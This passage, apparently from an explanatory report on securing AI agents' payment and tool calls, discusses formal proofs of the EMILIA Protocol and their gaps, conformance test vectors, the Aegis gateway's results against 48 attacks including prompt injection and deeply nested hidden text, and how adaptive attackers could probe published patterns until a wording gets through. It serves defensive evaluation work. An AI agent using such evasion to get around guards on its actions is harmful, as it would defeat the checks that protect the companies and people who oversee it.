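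Schrock's Tamarin model derives the single-use result from its rules. It creates one token-like fact for each registered action, and the execution rule consumes that fact. The result would have been circular if the model had instead used a Tamarin restriction to exclude every run in which an action executes twice. The result still assumes a perfect consumption store, because the model does not include events such as restoring the store from an old backup. The limit also applies to each registered action, so a company that registers the same invoice twice could pay it twice.

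### What the models leave out

| Outside the models | A failure that the proofs don't exclude |
|---|---|
| Parsers | The guard reads $500 and the payment service reads $5,000 from the same text |
| Arithmetic on amounts | The software mistakes 50,000 cents for $50,000 |
| Clocks | A slow clock keeps an expired approval alive |
| The authors of the policy | The policy asks for one approval where the company wanted two |
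| The inner workings of WebAuthn | An authenticator reports a fingerprint check that never took place |
| Collusion | Two managers approve a false invoice together |
| Host compromise | An intruder on the guard's machine pays without running the verifier |
| Physical effects | The payment service receives one request and pays twice |

Schrock names host compromise as a limit of the TLA+ and Alloy models, and the other rows as limits of the composed Tamarin model. The Tamarin model also assumes that signatures cannot be forged. *Break the ceremony*, EMILIA Protocol's public challenge to attackers, claims a proof that nobody can forge an authorization. That claim covers attacks that bypass the signature, but not attacks on the signature scheme itself.

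A separate Tamarin model of approval by several people covers only the case where two out of two managers must sign. The company in the invoice example requires two out of three, so this result doesn't apply to it. An Alloy model covers the general rule and confirms, for example, that no person fills two approval slots, but only within Alloy's size limit.

Even a property that holds in the model may be missing from the code. *Break the ceremony* lists a machine-checked guarantee that a delegate can never have more authority than the person who delegated to it, but Schrock concedes that the reference implementation still lacks that check.

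*Sound Verification of Security Protocols* (2022) presents a tool that translates a Tamarin model into specifications for a program's inputs and outputs. A second tool can then check the source code against those specifications. If the code passes, every property of event sequences that Tamarin proved for the model also holds for the program. Schrock does not claim such a link between model and code, and states that the two-out-of-two result is not a proof of production code.

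### Conformance vectors

A conformance vector tests code directly. It consists of a published input and the answer that every correct implementation must give. Schrock requires anyone who claims to verify approval bundles to publish and pass a set of hostile cases. Applied to the $500 payment, some of them would be:

| Input | Required answer |
|---|---|
| Approvals for $500, presented with a $5,000 payment | Refuse |
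| The right approvals, presented to the wrong payment service | Refuse |
| Signatures from two separate approval attempts | Refuse |
| Two signatures under a two-out-of-three policy, with the third manager's context unsigned | Accept |
| A policy service that doesn't answer in time | Indeterminate, with no payment and no blind retry |

The accepting case is needed because a verifier that never accepted anything could pass all the other cases. It also catches code that mistakenly requires "all three" instead of "two out of three".

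EMILIA Protocol's reference receipt verifiers in JavaScript, Python and Go agree on the published vectors. All three are in one repository, so Schrock describes their agreement as a consistency check across languages, not independent confirmation. The newer bundle procedure has a single verifier and 27 cases.

A Rust verifier written by someone outside the repository passed 164 vectors in 16 suites on 11 July 2026. This is stronger evidence, since a second programmer had to turn the format into working code. But the set of vectors has grown since then. Schrock also doesn't yet accept the verifier as a strict clean-room implementation (one built from the specification alone), because the statement about how its author built it predates the version that passed.

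As with the verifiers of *bounded_authority_protocol*, agreement on test vectors doesn't rule out a flaw in the specification itself. According to the abstract of the draft's revision 10, each approval would name its audience, but the example context had no such field. Verifiers that followed the example could have agreed with one another and still accepted an approval at the wrong service. Schrock added the field in revision 11, dated 9 August, about a month after the Rust result.

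The test software can also perform checks that the product doesn't. In the canonical JSON suite, the test programs themselves reject duplicate names and excessive nesting, because EMILIA Protocol's verifier packages receive data that other code has already parsed. A company that installs one of these packages behind a lenient parser won't get this protection, even though the suite passes. A security review would look for this kind of mistake and would also examine key storage, the database and the routes around the guard.

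### Forty-eight attacks against Aegis

Attack suites measure whether a guard stops harmful requests. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes an open-source gateway that intercepts an agent's tool calls in 14 frameworks. The gateway extracts all text from a call's arguments, compares it with 22 patterns of known attacks and then applies the company's policies. It allows the call, blocks it or holds it for human review. The gateway signs its log entries but issues no authorization artifact, and it can't stop calls made outside the client software it instruments.

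The researchers assembled 48 attacks from published techniques, and Aegis blocked all of them:

| Type of attack | Blocked |
|---|---|
| Database commands hidden in input (SQL injection) | 11 of 11 |
| Prompt injection | 11 of 11 |
| Shell commands hidden in input | 8 of 8 |
| File paths that escape a permitted folder | 7 of 7 |
| Access to sensitive files | 6 of 6 |
| Attacks buried deep inside nested arguments | 3 of 3 |
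| Sending data out | 2 of 2 |

The most informative attacks hid text at different levels of nesting. Aegis reads 32 levels deep and found the text at levels 9 and 20. It couldn't reach the text at level 50, so it failed closed by treating the call as suspicious.

The suite tests the wrong thing for the invoice agent, because a $5,000 payment to an attacker's account may contain no suspicious text. Only a policy on amounts and payees would stop such a payment. The patterns are useful for free-form tools that exact authorization handles badly, such as database queries and shell commands.

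Aegis also wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2%. All six were database queries that used "or" in a condition, as many attacks do. The rate therefore depends on how often an agent writes such queries, and an agent that produces reports could trigger far more false alarms than one that reads files.

### How to read a zero

A count of zero successful attacks doesn't mean that the chance of success is zero. Suppose each attack succeeds with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that all *n* attacks fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound:

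*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large.

| Result | 95% upper bound on *p* |
|---|---|
| 0 of 48 (Aegis) | 6.1% |
| 0 of 879 (Open Agent Passport, restrictive policy) | 0.34% |

If the true rate were above the bound, a result of zero would have occurred less than 5% of the time. Even at a rate of 0.34%, an attacker with 200 independent attempts would have about a 49% chance of succeeding at least once.

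Neither test meets the assumptions behind this calculation. Pattern matching is deterministic, so rerunning the 48 attacks would produce the same 48 blocks every time. Randomness could come only from the choice of attacks, but Yuan and colleagues chose theirs from known techniques instead of sampling at random from what attackers will try. They acknowledge that Aegis may miss new variants.

The attempts against the Open Agent Passport were not independent, because one person could try the same idea several times. If the 879 attempts represented only 50 distinct ideas, the upper bound on the attack success rate would rise from 0.34% to 5.8%. All the attempts also faced the same policy, which allowed no transfers.

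Attackers who adapt are a more serious problem, because they search for the one input that works. Anyone can download Aegis, read its 22 patterns and try wordings in private until one gets through. A deterministic guard will then let that wording through every time until someone changes the rules. Participants in Uchibeke's test, however, couldn't see the policy they were attacking.

A bound also applies only under the conditions of the test. Xu and colleagues found no unsafe execution in 9,584 cases, which gives an upper bound of about 0.03% on the rate of unsafe execution, but this bound holds only if the tools are labeled correctly.

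### Latency

Every check delays the action, and the published figures differ widely:

| System | Delay | What the figure covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Agent Passport | 53 ms median | Looking up the passport, evaluating the policy and signing the decision on a cloud server | The network trip between the agent and the server |
| Aegis | 8.3 ms median | Extracting text, a local web request, scanning and policy checks | Distance between machines, and waiting for a person |
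| CapLease | 0.92 ms mean | Issuing, preparing and committing one use in the ledger | Deciding whether the action is allowed |

These numbers aren't comparable across the three systems. CapLease's figure covers only database updates, while the other two include a policy decision. The figures also mix means and medians, and a few very slow requests raise a mean but barely affect a median. Nobody ran the three systems on the same hardware with the same requests.

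Where a system runs can affect its speed more than its design does. Uchibeke's local mode needs no network, but a check takes a median of 174 ms because each one starts a new Python process.

All these delays are small compared with the language model's response time, which Yuan and colleagues put at 1 to 30 seconds. The slowest checks matter more in a fail-closed system, because the guard refuses any action whose check exceeds the time limit. In Uchibeke's local mode, 5% of checks took 243 ms or longer. With Envoy's default limit of 200 ms, a guard would refuse at least one legitimate payment in 20. A company should measure the slowest 1% of checks on its own network, under normal load, before it sets the limit.

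### Missing outside evaluations

The people who built Aegis, the Open Agent Passport and CapLease designed the tests of their own systems, and none of the works described so far independently evaluates or replicates them. OxDeAI has no completed outside review either. Xu and colleagues compared CapLease with other groups' systems, but they chose tests that suit a ledger. Their supplement contains the pinned code versions and row-level results needed for a replication. In March 2026, Uchibeke promised to release the live-test data with a later paper.

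EMILIA Protocol's public challenge invites outsiders to attack the published protocol, its software kit and a sample receipt. According to the challenge's undated page, access to a separate test installation is still to come, and there have been no confirmed breaks. The page doesn't state how many people tried or for how long, and the company judges the submissions itself.
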